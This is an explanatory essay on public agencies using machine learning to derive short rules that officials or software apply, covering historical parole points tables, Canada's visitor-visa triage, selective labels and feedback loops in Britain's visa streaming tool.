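# Using machine learning to draft rules that officials apply themselves

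## How machine-drafted rules differ from automated decisions

Public bodies decide large numbers of similar cases, such as benefit claims, visa applications, parole requests and the release or detention of people awaiting trial. Machine learning, in which a computer program finds patterns in data without a programmer writing out every instruction, is used in this work in several ways. In the one described here, an algorithm searches records of past cases for facts associated with a given result. Analysts reduce its findings to a short set of conditions or points that fits on a page. Agency staff remove what they object to and approve the rest. Officials then apply the approved rules to new cases without using the algorithm.

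An invented agency will serve to introduce the terms. It pays a housing allowance to tenants on low incomes. Some claims turn out to rest on wrong income figures, and the agency then has to recover the money. It would like to ask for extra documents where a mistake is likely and to pay everyone else at once. Its records of 50,000 past claims are the *training data*. Each record holds *features*, which are recorded facts that a rule might use: whether the claimant's wages vary from month to month, whether she has moved in the past year, whether the agency has overpaid her before. Each record also holds the fact that the agency wants to predict, here whether a later check found an overpayment. That fact is the *target*. (The choice of target matters a great deal, since an overpayment that nobody looked for leaves no record.)

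A learning algorithm compares the features with the target across all the records and produces a *model*, a procedure that predicts the target from a claim's features. Some models are so large that no person can follow them. *Rule derivation* is the step that produces a *rule-set*, which is small enough for a person to read and apply. Suppose the agency's rule-set gives a claim two points for varying wages, one for a move in the past year and three for an earlier overpayment. If the total reaches the *threshold* of three, the official asks for payslips and holds the payment until they arrive.

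### One claim under four arrangements

Rosa is a cook whose shifts changed every month last year, and she moved in the spring. Her claim includes a letter from her employer confirming that she now has a fixed salary. No feature in the agency's records captures that letter.

In the first arrangement, the official applies the approved page herself. She adds two points and one, which reaches the threshold, and then reads the letter. The main reason for asking Rosa for payslips was that her wages varied, and the letter shows they no longer do. The official pays the claim and records why she departed from the recommendation (an *override*). A colleague with forty files to clear might have followed the recommendation without reading the letter.

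The second arrangement keeps the same three lines but has software apply them. The software sorts claims into a fast queue and a queue for document checks, which is called *triage*. Canada's immigration department sorts some visa applications with rules of this kind. Rosa's claim goes into the queue for document checks, where an official opens the file and finds the letter, so little changes for her. The change mainly affects claims in the fast queue, which officials may look at briefly or not at all. If another claimant with a single point has enclosed a letter about a second job, the letter may go unread.

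In the third arrangement, the official sees a score beside the file instead of a page. A model computes the score from two hundred features, and Rosa's is, say, 0.71. The official can still read the letter, but she cannot tell whether it addresses the reasons for the score, because 0.71 may come mostly from the wages, the move, or some combination that no one has described to her.

In the fourth, software holds Rosa's payment and sends the request for payslips without any official taking part. No one reads the letter unless Rosa complains. The software may run the large model or the three readable lines. Automation and machine learning are separate, since software can also apply rules that a legislature wrote.

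| Arrangement | When learning happens | Who can read the logic | Who sees facts the rules omit | How an error spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official applies the rules by hand | Before approval | Anyone who has the page | The official, in every file she reads | Through each official who follows the bad line, until every office has a corrected page |
| Software applies the rules and sorts cases | Before approval, and again if the agency derives new rules | Anyone who has the page, though staff can work without it | Officials, in the files they open | To every claim at once, until someone changes the software |
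| Model computes a score for an official | Before use, and again at each retraining | Often nobody in full | The official, who cannot tell what the score already covers | Into every score, where it may show only in statistics |
| Software decides alone | Before use, with or without retraining | Depends on whether it runs short rules or a large model | Nobody, until a claimant objects | To every decision, with claimants the likeliest to notice |

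The contrast in the first column is whether the agency still needs the model after training. With hand-applied rules, it can switch the model off and keep deciding cases from the written rules, whereas a scoring system needs the trained model for every new claim. The timing of training doesn't usually distinguish the two, because a scoring model also normally finishes training before it processes Rosa's claim.

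Common ways of classifying automation leave out rules that a machine drafts and officials apply. *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, by two Canadian government authors, McEvenue and Mann (2021), sets out a spectrum with five positions. It runs from software that only sorts files by complexity, through software that adds a synopsis or a recommendation, to automated decisions with human review and finally without it. Software handles the individual case in all five, so the spectrum doesn't cover an official who applies learned rules by hand. McEvenue and Mann acknowledge in a note under the diagram that it leaves out human involvement in the design of the system. They advise agencies to take more care over administrative law the more an AI tool affects the decision process. An agency that judged this effect by the software running when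 a decision is made would give hand-applied rules the least scrutiny, even if the algorithm's draft settled most outcomes.

A machine-drafted rule might also be wrong. Suppose the agency once ran extra checks on people who had recently moved. It found more overpayments among them because it looked harder. The algorithm then learned from those records and drafted a rule that adds a point for having recently moved. Officials who judge each claim for themselves make mistakes too, but their mistakes differ from one official to another, while a shared rule repeats the same mistake in every office, always at the expense of the same people.

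One advantage of a short rule-set is that people can point to a bad line in it. *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) derives a points checklist that predicts missed court dates, to help American judges decide whom to release before trial. The first version had five features. It gave a defendant three points for unstable housing, as many as for two or more earlier missed court dates. The researchers judged that this might be statistically true and still harm poorer defendants. After discussions with experts in the prosecutor's office that had supplied the data, they kept only two features, age and earlier missed court dates. The experts needed no training in statistics to discuss the draft, because all of it fit in a small table of points.

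### Points tables before machine learning

Officials worked with rules derived from records long before anyone used the term machine learning. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, traces the idea to a 1923 paper by Hornell Hart, who wanted to score candidates for parole on items that seemed to predict success. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, carried it out in 1928 with the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He sorted the men by 21 items, including type of offence, number of associates and nationality, and worked out how often each subgroup broke parole. A man got one point for each of his subgroups that had a violation rate below the overall rate. In Burgess's published table of 1,000 men, 1.5 per cent of those with 16 points or more had violated parole, against 76 per cent of those with two to four.

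The procedure involved only counting and adding, but it already had training data, features, a target and a set of rules that others could apply. Illinois introduced it in 1933. In *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability*, an article from the following years, Laune reports that the state employed sociologists to score every male prisoner in its penitentiary who came before the Parole Board.

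Burgess's table is also an early example of how objectionable factors can remain in a rule that anyone can read. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, show that the factors he considered included race or nationality and a prisoner's "social type", with categories such as hobo, gangster and ne'er-do-well. Clark Tibbitts, Burgess's former research assistant, built a similar table in which being Black and coming from a Black neighbourhood each counted against a man. None of these items were hidden in a formula, but the people who could have removed them did not.

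The tables also predicted less well than the steep gradient in Burgess's figures suggests. Most prisoners had middling scores, close to the average risk, where a table helps little. Schuessler reports that Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan tested 22 published tables and found that, on average, they cut prediction errors by only 16 per cent compared with forecasting the more common outcome for everybody. The tables also became less accurate over time. When Michael Hakeem checked an Illinois table of 1938 against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violation rates had fallen at every score, and the table overstated them by about 13 per cent on average.

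A weak predictive model can still be more accurate than the people who use it. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed the studies then available comparing "clinical" prediction, in which a trained person weighs up the case, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula combines the facts. Meehl, a psychologist, concluded that formulas did better. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he wrote that the many later studies had "tended overwhelmingly" to produce the same result.

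Many of the formulas in Meehl's review were cruder than they could have been. Burgess's table, for example, gave every item the same weight. In 1979 the psychologist Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the weights hardly mattered. His *improper* linear models add up the features using weights that nobody has optimised, such as equal weights. He tested this on graduate students at the University of Oregon, whose teachers had rated them some years after admission. The admissions committee's judgements correlated 0.19 with those ratings (based on only 23 students), a fitted formula reached 0.38, and three equally weighted measures reached 0.48. Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes thought they needed 15 or 20 observations per feature to predict better than equal ones.

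His explanation was that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then gave each an overall rating of severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula built from the features the same doctors had coded did.

Another of Dawes's results applies to agencies whose records contain past decisions but no later outcomes. Researchers fitted a formula to an expert's judgements, without using any outcomes, and used the formula in the expert's place. In one study, 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades. Their predictions correlated 0.33 on average with the real grades, and the formulas that imitated them reached 0.50. Most of the gain came from adding up the same sensible facts in the same way every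 time, rather than from the weights the students gave them. Formulas with random weights reached 0.51, as long as each weight had the right sign, and equal weights reached 0.60.

The American federal parole authorities began routinely using a points system, the Salient Factor Score, in the 1970s. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category*, the score was meant to structure discretion and make decisions more equal. Researchers derived it from one sample of prisoners released in 1970 and tested it on two others before the U.S. Board of Parole adopted it. The board's successor, the U.S. Parole Commission (1995), was still applying the 1981 version at every prisoner's initial parole hearing more than twenty years after the 1972 pilot. It had recently checked that version against prisoners released in 1987. Hakeem's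 results had shown that such checks were necessary.

### The case for the design, and the doubts

Modern advocates such as Jung and colleagues want rules that a judge or doctor can apply mentally, without a computer and with very little information, because they reason that people keep using a tool that takes them no time. They also want the reasons for each decision to be visible and decisions to be more consistent. In the court records they studied, some judges released more than 90 per cent of defendants and others about half, so a defendant's chance of release depended heavily on the judge. They estimate that their two-feature rule would have released 79 per cent of defendants, compared with the judges' 69 per cent, with marginally fewer missed court dates. This can only be an estimate because no record shows what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the result still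 held when they repeated the calculation for each judge.

Room for judgement is the part of the case that is hardest to reconcile with the rest. The encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl* recounts his well-known example, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The clinician should ignore the formula. Rosa's letter is a similarly decisive fact, and an official who sees the whole file can take it into account. Meehl added, however, that mental health professionals seldom have facts so clear, and so could rarely justify setting a valid prediction aside. The studies that favour rules over unaided judgement therefore also count against letting officials depart from the rules freely. Benefits officials may have clear facts more often than Meehl's clinicians, since their files are full of documentary evidence, but this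 would need to be established for each kind of case.

People may also abandon a good rule because they can see its mistakes. Dawes recalls a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that gave up a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although as far as he knew no clinician had ever outperformed it. Officials can make the opposite mistake and stop reading the file. Under the first arrangement, an official can add up Rosa's points in ten seconds but needs ten minutes to read her file. McEvenue and Mann warn that when a tool flags something in an application, the decision-maker should still review the whole application and not treat the flag as settling the outcome.

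An official who can read a rule may still miss whom it disadvantages. The problem with unstable housing was obvious from the wording. "Moved in the past year" looks harmless, and an official could approve it without asking who moves most often, perhaps young people, recent refugees, or women who have left violent partners. To find out, she would have to run the rule on past claims and see whose payments it would delay.

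## How Canada's immigration department turned past visa decisions into rules

The best documented government example of rule derivation comes from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal department whose officers decide visa applications. According to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, applications for temporary resident visas (usually called visitor visas, for tourism, family visits and other short stays) were rising, so in 2017 senior managers approved a proposal to have machine-learning models generate if-then rules. A pilot began in 2018.

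McEvenue and Mann described the pilot in 2019, while working for IRCC and Justice Canada. They write that the department wanted its first use to involve fairly routine decisions, lower stakes than in permanent residence or citizenship cases, a fast-growing workload, and a large stock of well-structured records. Online visitor visa applications from China and India met all of these conditions.

An officer assessing a visitor visa application decides whether the applicant is eligible and whether she is admissible. The learned rules deal only with *eligibility*, which means meeting the requirements for a visit, including having enough money for the trip and satisfying the officer that she will leave when her stay ends. *Admissibility* means that nothing, such as a criminal record or a security concern, bars her from Canada.

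### From 180,000 decisions to a set of rules

The project team started with China. They trained a model to predict officers' decisions, using more than 180,000 applications on which the Beijing office had made final decisions between January 2015 and December 2017. The aim was to find the factors that had led officers to approve almost unanimously. The model only had to pick out applications so clear-cut that they didn't need an experienced officer, because difficult ones would go to an officer anyway.

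The National Research Council, a federal research organisation, reviewed the method in 2018. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, reports from this review that the model was a *decision tree*, a branching series of questions. An analyst can write out each path through a tree as an if-then rule. IRCC keeps its real rules secret, so the example here is invented. Suppose the tree asks whether the applicant has held a Canadian visa before and then whether she has a job, and 99 per cent of past applicants who answered yes to both got a visa. The rule would be that if an applicant has held a Canadian visa and has a job, the software approves her eligibility.

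Refusals made up a fairly small share of the records, which makes it harder to train a useful model. If officers had approved 90 per cent of applications, a model that approved everybody would have been right 90 per cent of the time without learning anything. The review discusses one remedy, *under-sampling*, in which analysts leave some approvals out of the training data so that refusals make up a larger share. The training data then has a higher proportion of refusals than officers see, so analysts have to test the model on records with the ordinary mix before they can trust its approval rates.

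The reviewers praised the decision tree's transparency but recommended trying more complex models, such as neural networks and *random forests*, which combine the results of many trees. IRCC stayed with decision trees because it could explain them. A senior officer reviewed and approved the resulting rules for use.

The council also endorsed retraining the models every three months. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the department controls every update and that the system doesn't create or use new rules on its own. Retraining can therefore only propose changes to the approved rules, and people have to accept those changes before they affect an application.

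Training a model on past decisions is questionable because the model also learns the officers' mistakes. Where it could, the department also fed the system information about approved visitors who later broke the terms of their stay. It could not do the same for people whom officers had refused, because they had no stay in Canada to record.

### What happens to an application

Software applies the rules at the visa office. It first sets aside any application with a complicating feature, such as a child travelling with the applicant, and sorts the rest into three bins by complexity. In the low-complexity categories, the software approves eligibility automatically and an officer checks only admissibility. The software can't refuse anyone, and officers decide both eligibility and admissibility for all other applications in the traditional way.

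Officers make the final decision on every application, but they may not have considered every part of it. When a file in the low-complexity categories reaches an officer, the software has already approved eligibility. She can overturn that approval if she comes across something that casts doubt on it, but her task at that stage is to check admissibility, so she may have little reason to look for problems with eligibility.

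The Canadian case therefore fits only part of the design in which officials apply machine-drafted rules themselves. As in that design, the learning ended before any new application arrived, and a person read and approved the resulting rules. But software applies them, and Das and colleagues found in the department's impact assessment that officers do not know what the rules are, so an officer can't decide that a rule makes no sense for a particular applicant. The case is useful evidence of how an agency gets from past decisions to approved rules, but it offers little evidence of how officials behave when they apply such rules by hand.

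### What 99.5 per cent agreement measures

Every day during the pilot, officers reviewed a random 10 per cent of the cases the system had processed. McEvenue and Mann report that officers agreed with the model's decisions 99.5 per cent of the time. By late 2019 the system had triaged more than 160,000 applications and approved eligibility in over 55,000 of them, about a third.

This is good evidence that the software did what officers would have done. Officers would have disagreed more often with a rule based on a chance pattern in the Beijing records. At the same rate of disagreement, they would have objected to roughly 275 of the 55,000 automatic approvals.

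This agreement is much weaker evidence that the approvals were correct, because the model learned from officers' decisions and was then checked against more of them. Suppose officers had long been too confident that retired applicants would go home. The model would have learned to approve retired applicants, the reviewing officers would have approved them too, and agreement would have been close to perfect. To discover the mistake, someone would need to know how many of those visitors overstayed.

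The check was also easy to pass, because the model picked out the kinds of application that officers almost always approve. Since the model can only approve applications, the agreement rate doesn't account for the people it missed. If the rules left out first-time travellers who were just as reliable as everyone else, those travellers would wait for an officer, and no reviewer would record a disagreement.

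McEvenue and Mann report a very low incidence of later adverse outcomes among the cases the model processed, and they take this as further confirmation of its accuracy. But they don't give the rate or compare it with the rate for similar visitors whom officers had approved themselves. They also don't say whether the reviewing officers knew the model's decision before giving their own. If they did, some of the agreement may have come from officers deferring to the model.

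### The Policy Playbook

In June 2019 IRCC completed the first version of its *Policy Playbook on Automated Decision Support*, which guides staff who design such systems but does not require strict compliance. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the immigration minister, still lists the playbook among the department's safeguards.

The Playbook advises designers to pursue automation when virtually any officer would reach the same conclusion from the facts, and advises against it when reasonable minds might differ about the case. The search for near-unanimous approvals in the Beijing records had already applied this test.

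Labels can also influence officers, who may read green, yellow and red as instructions to approve or refuse a file. The labels "straightforward", "average" and "complex" indicate only how much work a file is likely to take. The wider principle is that officers should be "informed, not led to conclusions". Under the Playbook, a system that gives officers no real opportunity to reflect counts as an automated decision-maker, even if an officer enters the final decision.

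Under the most important principle, the department may approve an applicant because she resembles people who succeeded in the past, but it may not refuse her because she resembles people who failed. A refusal needs evidence about her. In the Playbook's example, software could justifiably refuse someone whose passport appears in Interpol's database of stolen and lost documents, since that is a verifiable fact about her own passport. It could not justifiably refuse her on the grounds that passport fraud is common in her country. The principle treats approvals and refusals differently because a mistaken refusal would harm the applicant, whereas the department takes on the risk of a mistaken approval.

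This protects people from the worst result but doesn't treat them equally. Applicants who resemble successful visitors have their eligibility approved quickly while others wait, although no officer has yet looked at either group's evidence. As Das and colleagues point out, the time savings go mainly to people who already looked low-risk. IRCC answers that automatic approvals free officers to spend more time on everyone else. That is plausible, and the department could test it by publishing how long non-routine applicants waited before and after the change.

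### Expansion, review and secrecy

In January 2022 IRCC extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. It updated the models for China and India and added a third to cover all other countries. IRCC (2022) announced that the system had by then helped sort and process more than a million applications, and that it made assessing routine files 87 per cent faster. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing from that May, specifies that the 87 per cent figure refers to assessing the eligibility of non-complex files. The applicant's total wait may therefore shrink by much less.

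The department has since used machine-learned rules in other programmes, alongside rules that officers wrote from their expertise. The table is based on IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

| Type of application | Where the rules come from | What the software can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas from outside Canada | Officers and machine learning | Eligibility |
| Visitor records, for people already in Canada | Officers and machine learning | Eligibility |
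| Spouses and partners, in Canada or overseas | Officers and machine learning | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant |
| Private sponsorship of refugees | Officers only | The sponsor's part |
| Work permit extensions and International Experience Canada permits | Officers only | Eligibility |
| Electronic travel authorisations | Officers only | The whole application, in some cases |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine | Officers only | The whole application, in some cases |

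Learned rules never decide anything beyond an applicant's eligibility. When software approves a whole application, it uses only rules that officers wrote. The department may be cautious about learned rules, or the reasons may be practical. A new emergency programme, for example, has no past decisions to learn from.

One senior officer approved the rules for the original pilot. IRCC now says four groups review the rules. Legal experts consider the criteria in the legislation and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Policy experts compare the rules with federal guidance on automated decisions, migration officers assess whether the rules are relevant to the programme, and data analysts check that the rules group applications consistently and sensibly.

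Nobody outside the department can repeat these checks, because IRCC doesn't publish the rules. It says secrecy helps prevent fraud. An applicant who knew that a certain reason for travel led to automatic approval could falsely claim it. The Playbook, however, advises designers to assume that any rule might become public, and to rely as far as possible on facts that are hard to falsify, such as bank records. Following this advice weakens the case for keeping the rules secret.

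Keeping the rules secret also loses much of the benefit of making them short. The Canadian department's reviewers can point out a bad line in the rules, as the experts did with Jung and colleagues' checklist, but applicants, their lawyers and the officers who handle the files cannot.

### Using learned patterns to look for fraud

IRCC handles learned patterns differently in its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which it introduced after pilots in 2020 and 2021. The tool looks for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed an attempt to misuse a programme, for instance by finding that a document was fraudulent. Staff in separate risk assessment units review the patterns and decide whether new applications need extra checks, such as verifying a document with its issuer.

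The officers who decide applications do not see the tool's output. According to IRCC's *Tools that protect the security of our immigration system*, only the risk assessment units know that the tool is scanning a given type of application. The deciding officer sees the result of a check, and the unit might have ordered that check even without the tool. IRCC separates the roles so that officers do not refuse applicants merely because software flagged them. For example, if a bank confirms that an applicant's statement is genuine, the officer receives the confirmation instead of a risk score, though the officer can still tell that somebody thought the statement worth checking.

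With this tool, learned patterns pass through people before they affect individual cases. That makes it closer than visa triage to a system in which officials apply the rules by hand, although software still scans the applications. Statistics Canada, the national statistics agency, independently reviewed the design. The patterns may partly reflect where officers looked, as with the housing agency's extra checks on people who had moved.

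Lawyers have little evidence of how the separation works in practice. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer interviewed in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, has seen risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. This could mean that risk flags rarely reach officers, or that officers rarely write them down. She argues that officers who know a file is flagged as high-risk are more likely to look for reasons to refuse it.

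### What the public documents show

According to IRCC's internal data, software running rules of this kind had assessed more than 7 million applications by 2026. The AI Strategy rules out "black box" models, whose logic people cannot follow, for decisions on applications. It repeats that the tools do not refuse anyone or recommend refusal.

The department describes its tools less consistently. In the 2026 briefing note, IRCC distinguishes routine automation, which follows rules set up by humans, from intelligent automation, which uses AI to learn and make decisions, and says it doesn't use the latter. The visa rules fit neither description well, because an algorithm found them in past decisions but they stay fixed while the software applies them. A reader of the note could easily conclude that officers came up with the rules.

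Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments also publish *algorithmic impact assessments*, questionnaires that score a system's likely effects from level 1 to level 4. IRCC's *Inquiry of Ministry* (2023) lists seven that IRCC had published by then, more than any other federal body. Four of the seven systems used AI, and all seven scored level 2, or moderate impact.

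The assessment for visa triage contains 65 questions about risk, only nine of which invite a long answer. Das and colleagues found that it describes bias tests and other safeguards but repeatedly states that the supporting material is not public. The assessment mentions testing for gender differences but has little on nationality or wealth, which applicants often suspect of influencing their results.

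Published technical reviews fill only some of these gaps. IRCC's *Advanced Analytics Triage of Overseas Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) includes the National Research Council's report, with a warning that the report predates the Directive and doesn't cover all of the Directive's considerations. The report also predates the model for the rest of the world by more than three years. IRCC's *Advanced Analytics Triage of Visitor Record Applications*, which covers a newer tool, includes the executive summary of a review by Shared Services Canada, another federal body.

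### How applicants experience the system

Das and colleagues compared these documents with 3,227 posts they collected in September 2025 from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by topic, then closely read three groups specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5 per cent of the posts.

Many of these applicants were trying to work out what the department wanted. The decision tree was transparent to the council's reviewers, but applicants had only each other's results to go on. One person asked the forum whether C$1,500 was too little for a four-hour layover in Canada. Their friend had listed that amount and been refused a transit visa, partly because the officer found his finances insufficient for the purpose of his trip. Others replied to posts like this with advice from their own cases, such as providing proof of property or a letter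 from an employer.

Delay was another common subject. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused once wanted them with her for the birth in November, and wondered whether to reapply immediately or wait. The impact assessment rates the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", mainly because the system only sorts files and approves eligibility. The researchers argue that such ratings leave out how waiting affects people's jobs and families.

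The posts are good evidence that applicants were confused, but we can learn little from them about the triage itself. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of applicants, and the researchers do not treat them as one. None of the posters could know how the software had sorted their files. For example, an officer refused the traveller, who might have received the same letter before 2018.

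In response to the study, IRCC told New Canadian Media that its tools mostly follow rules, that people supervise them, and that the tools neither make decisions nor change officers' decisions. The claim that they don't make decisions is hard to reconcile with the department's website, which lists the visa system under "Automated decision making" and describes how it approves eligibility. IRCC also pointed to its impact assessments, AI Strategy and public AI Register as evidence of transparency, and noted that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration.

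Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, told the same outlet that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software classified them. The records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a part. To argue that a rule had wrongly kept her out of the fast group, an applicant would first have to find out that the rule existed.

It is not known whether the rules treat some nationalities worse than others. In 2022 a parliamentary committee investigated low approval rates for study permits among French-speaking Africans, which had fallen as far as 27 per cent, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. The visitor visa rules were not based on those study permit decisions. But if similar bias affected visitor visas, a search for applicants whom officers almost always approved would tend to leave out the same people. According to New Canadian Media,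 no comparable independent review has examined whether the triage system produces uneven outcomes.

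## Choosing the records and the outcome the rules are learned from

Before an algorithm can derive any rules, the agency has to choose whether to have it predict what officials decided, as Canada did with visa approvals, or what happened to people afterwards. Nearly every closed file contains a decision, so records of decisions have few gaps, but they preserve the officials' habits and mistakes. Later events, such as an overpayment or a missed court date, are usually closer to what the agency cares about. However, the agency knows about them only for some people, and which people depends largely on its own earlier decisions.

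### Rules learned from decisions

In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) measured how much of officials' decision-making a few simple rules can reproduce. They studied homeless services in St. Louis, Missouri, between 2007 and 2014, when caseworkers had no formula for assigning households to services. Most of the analysis concerns emergency shelter and transitional housing, which is the more intensive of the two. Households that receive transitional housing are generally less likely to need homeless services again.

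An algorithm searched 34 features, including age, income and calls to a telephone hotline, and built decision trees no more than four questions deep. The researchers scored each tree by its AUC. For transitional housing, this is the probability that the tree ranks a randomly chosen household that received it above a randomly chosen household that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The short trees scored 0.76 for emergency shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing. A larger model that combined a hundred or more trees scored 0.95 and 0.94, respectively.

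The caseworkers were therefore very consistent, but four questions could not capture everything they did. Across all the services in the study, the short trees wrongly predicted 3,065 of 12,546 assignments, about a quarter.

Some of the patterns the trees captured would make troubling rules. Transitional housing went to households headed by men who earned up to about $667 a month, if they had called the hotline before or were under 23, and to households headed by women under 19. The researchers suggest that men may have had priority because more of them had problems such as addiction, disability or mental illness. If so, the caseworkers were responding to those problems, but an agency that adopted the tree would favour men, and a 30-year-old woman with the same problems would no longer get transitional housing.

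Pokharel and colleagues interpret the quarter of decisions that the tree predicted wrongly as caseworkers' discretion. In 688 cases the tree predicted emergency shelter and the household got transitional housing, and in 749 cases the reverse happened. Both groups were less vulnerable than other households with the same prediction. The researchers estimated that the 688 households gained more from transitional housing than a random group would have, although the caseworkers had no such estimates. They estimated that the other 749 stood to lose about as much from getting emergency shelter instead as a random group would, so the evidence of caseworkers' skill comes from the 688 households moved to transitional housing.

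Based on these figures, an agency that required its caseworkers to follow the short tree would lose some of their best decisions. However, the gains are a model's predictions, and nobody observed how the same household fared under both services. The larger model also predicted most assignments well, so much of the apparent discretion may have been regular practice that needed more than four questions to describe.

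An agency can reduce these problems by learning rules only from near-unanimous decisions, as Canada did, but the rules then cover only the easy cases. It could also learn rules that predict an outcome instead of past decisions. In St. Louis, the obvious outcome was whether a household returned to homeless services within two years.

Choosing the outcome is also a policy decision. Federal guidelines often called for caseworkers to put the most vulnerable households first, while funding depended on getting households out of homelessness. A very vulnerable household may gain little from an intensive service, so officials using rules designed only to prevent returns to homelessness might pass it over. The agency has to decide who should come first before it chooses the outcome, because the algorithm will optimize for whichever outcome it is given.

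### Rules learned from outcomes

Agencies often learn the outcome of a case only if an official decided or checked it in a certain way. In 2017 Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels* problem. A "label" is the recorded value of the target, such as "fraud found".

Suppose the housing agency from the earlier example has two districts, with 500 claims in each and fraud in 10 per cent of them. Officials check 100 randomly chosen claims in the first district and find ten cases of fraud. In the second they check 20 and find two. Nobody knows whether the other 880 claims are fraudulent. If the analysts count unchecked claims as honest, they will calculate a fraud rate of 2 per cent in the first district and 0.4 per cent in the second. An algorithm that learned from these records would treat the first district as five times riskier, and might draft a rule that adds points for living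 there.

The analysts can avoid this error by leaving out the unchecked claims. Ten cases in 100 checks and two cases in 20 checks are both a rate of 10 per cent. But this works only because the officials chose claims at random. If the second district's officials had picked the 20 claims that looked most suspicious, they might have found eight cases. The rate per check would then be 40 per cent, and the second district would wrongly look four times riskier than the first.

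Random checks are the most reliable remedy, but they are expensive. If 10 per cent of claims are fraudulent, nine out of ten checks would fall on honest claimants, who would have to find documents and perhaps wait for their money. The agency would also need to make many checks, since a random sample of 20 claims would contain no fraud about one time in eight.

For some decisions, such as Canada's visa refusals, random checks are impossible because a refused visitor has no stay to check. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) faced this problem with American bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge has released him. A judge may also notice things that the records omit, such as a family that has come to court to support the defendant. A released defendant and a detained one can then look identical in the data even though the judge had good reason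 to treat them differently. Releasing some defendants at random would supply the missing outcomes but put the public at risk. Researchers usually estimate the missing outcomes instead, as Jung and colleagues did for their checklist.

An agency may also lack reliable outcome records for almost everybody. A visitor to Britain has to satisfy an official that she will leave at the end of her visit, so overstaying would be a natural outcome to learn visa rules from. *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the chief inspector of borders and immigration, explains why the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, doesn't use it. The department's departure records miss some journeys, including some through the Common Travel Area that Britain shares with Ireland, so a visitor with no recorded departure may have left on time. The department's risk profiles for sorting visa applications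 instead rely mainly on asylum claims by people who came on a visa and on refusals for false statements or documents.

The inspectors examined the records of 100 people whom the department had formally identified as overstayers, and 85 of the cases involved an asylum claim. This does not show that asylum claims are a good substitute measure of overstaying, because the sample could not have included people who overstayed and avoided all contact with the authorities. Overstayers usually come to the department's attention through the police, an enforcement operation or an application of their own, and anyone who claims asylum has to contact the authorities.

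Better outcome records would help, but they take years to build. During the inspection in 2025, the Home Office was developing a system called Counting In, Counting Out. It should improve the department's departure data but will still not record some journeys through the Common Travel Area. Staff were already using at least 23 computer systems to identify and manage overstayers, and many complained that the systems did not work together.

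### When rules choose the next training data

Selective labels can become a lasting problem once an agency uses its rules to decide whom to check. Suppose the housing agency can make 120 checks a year and divides them between the two identical districts in proportion to the fraud it found in each the year before. Last year it found ten cases from 100 checks in the first district and two from 20 checks in the second. It therefore divides this year's checks the same way and on average finds ten cases and two again, so the split never corrects itself.

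A stricter rule that sent all 120 checks to the first district would make things worse. The agency would find about twelve cases there and none in the second district, and any algorithm trained on that year's records would estimate that the second district had no fraud.

The agency can break this *feedback loop* by reserving some checks for randomly chosen claims and using only those to measure risk. If it reserved 20 checks in each district, it would expect to find two cases in each. This would leave fewer checks for claims that look suspicious. The agency would also need to combine several years of results before trusting them, and the pattern of fraud might change in that time.

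The best-known allegation of such a loop concerns the *streaming tool* that the Home Office used for visa applications from 2015 to 2020. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes it as a decision tree of yes/no questions that rated each application green, amber or red. Staff regularly updated it with data on known immigration abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions, and with feedback from the officials who decided applications. The full details of the tool remain unknown (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*), so it is unclear whether an algorithm or staff drafted the questions.

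The ratings affected how closely officials looked at an application. The visa office in Croydon, south London, expected an official to decide 75 green visitor applications a day but 25 red ones. In January and February 2017 it approved 96 per cent of green applications, 81 per cent of amber ones and 49 per cent of red ones. Managers had to review decisions that went against the rating, such as refusing a green application. Apart from general quality checks, nobody had to review decisions that agreed with the rating, so a mistaken green approval could easily go unnoticed.

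The Home Office also confirmed that nationality was one of the factors. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), applicants of listed nationalities automatically received a red rating. A minister had authorised closer scrutiny of these applicants. A nationality could be listed for a high number of "adverse events", which included refused applications as well as overstaying and unauthorised work.

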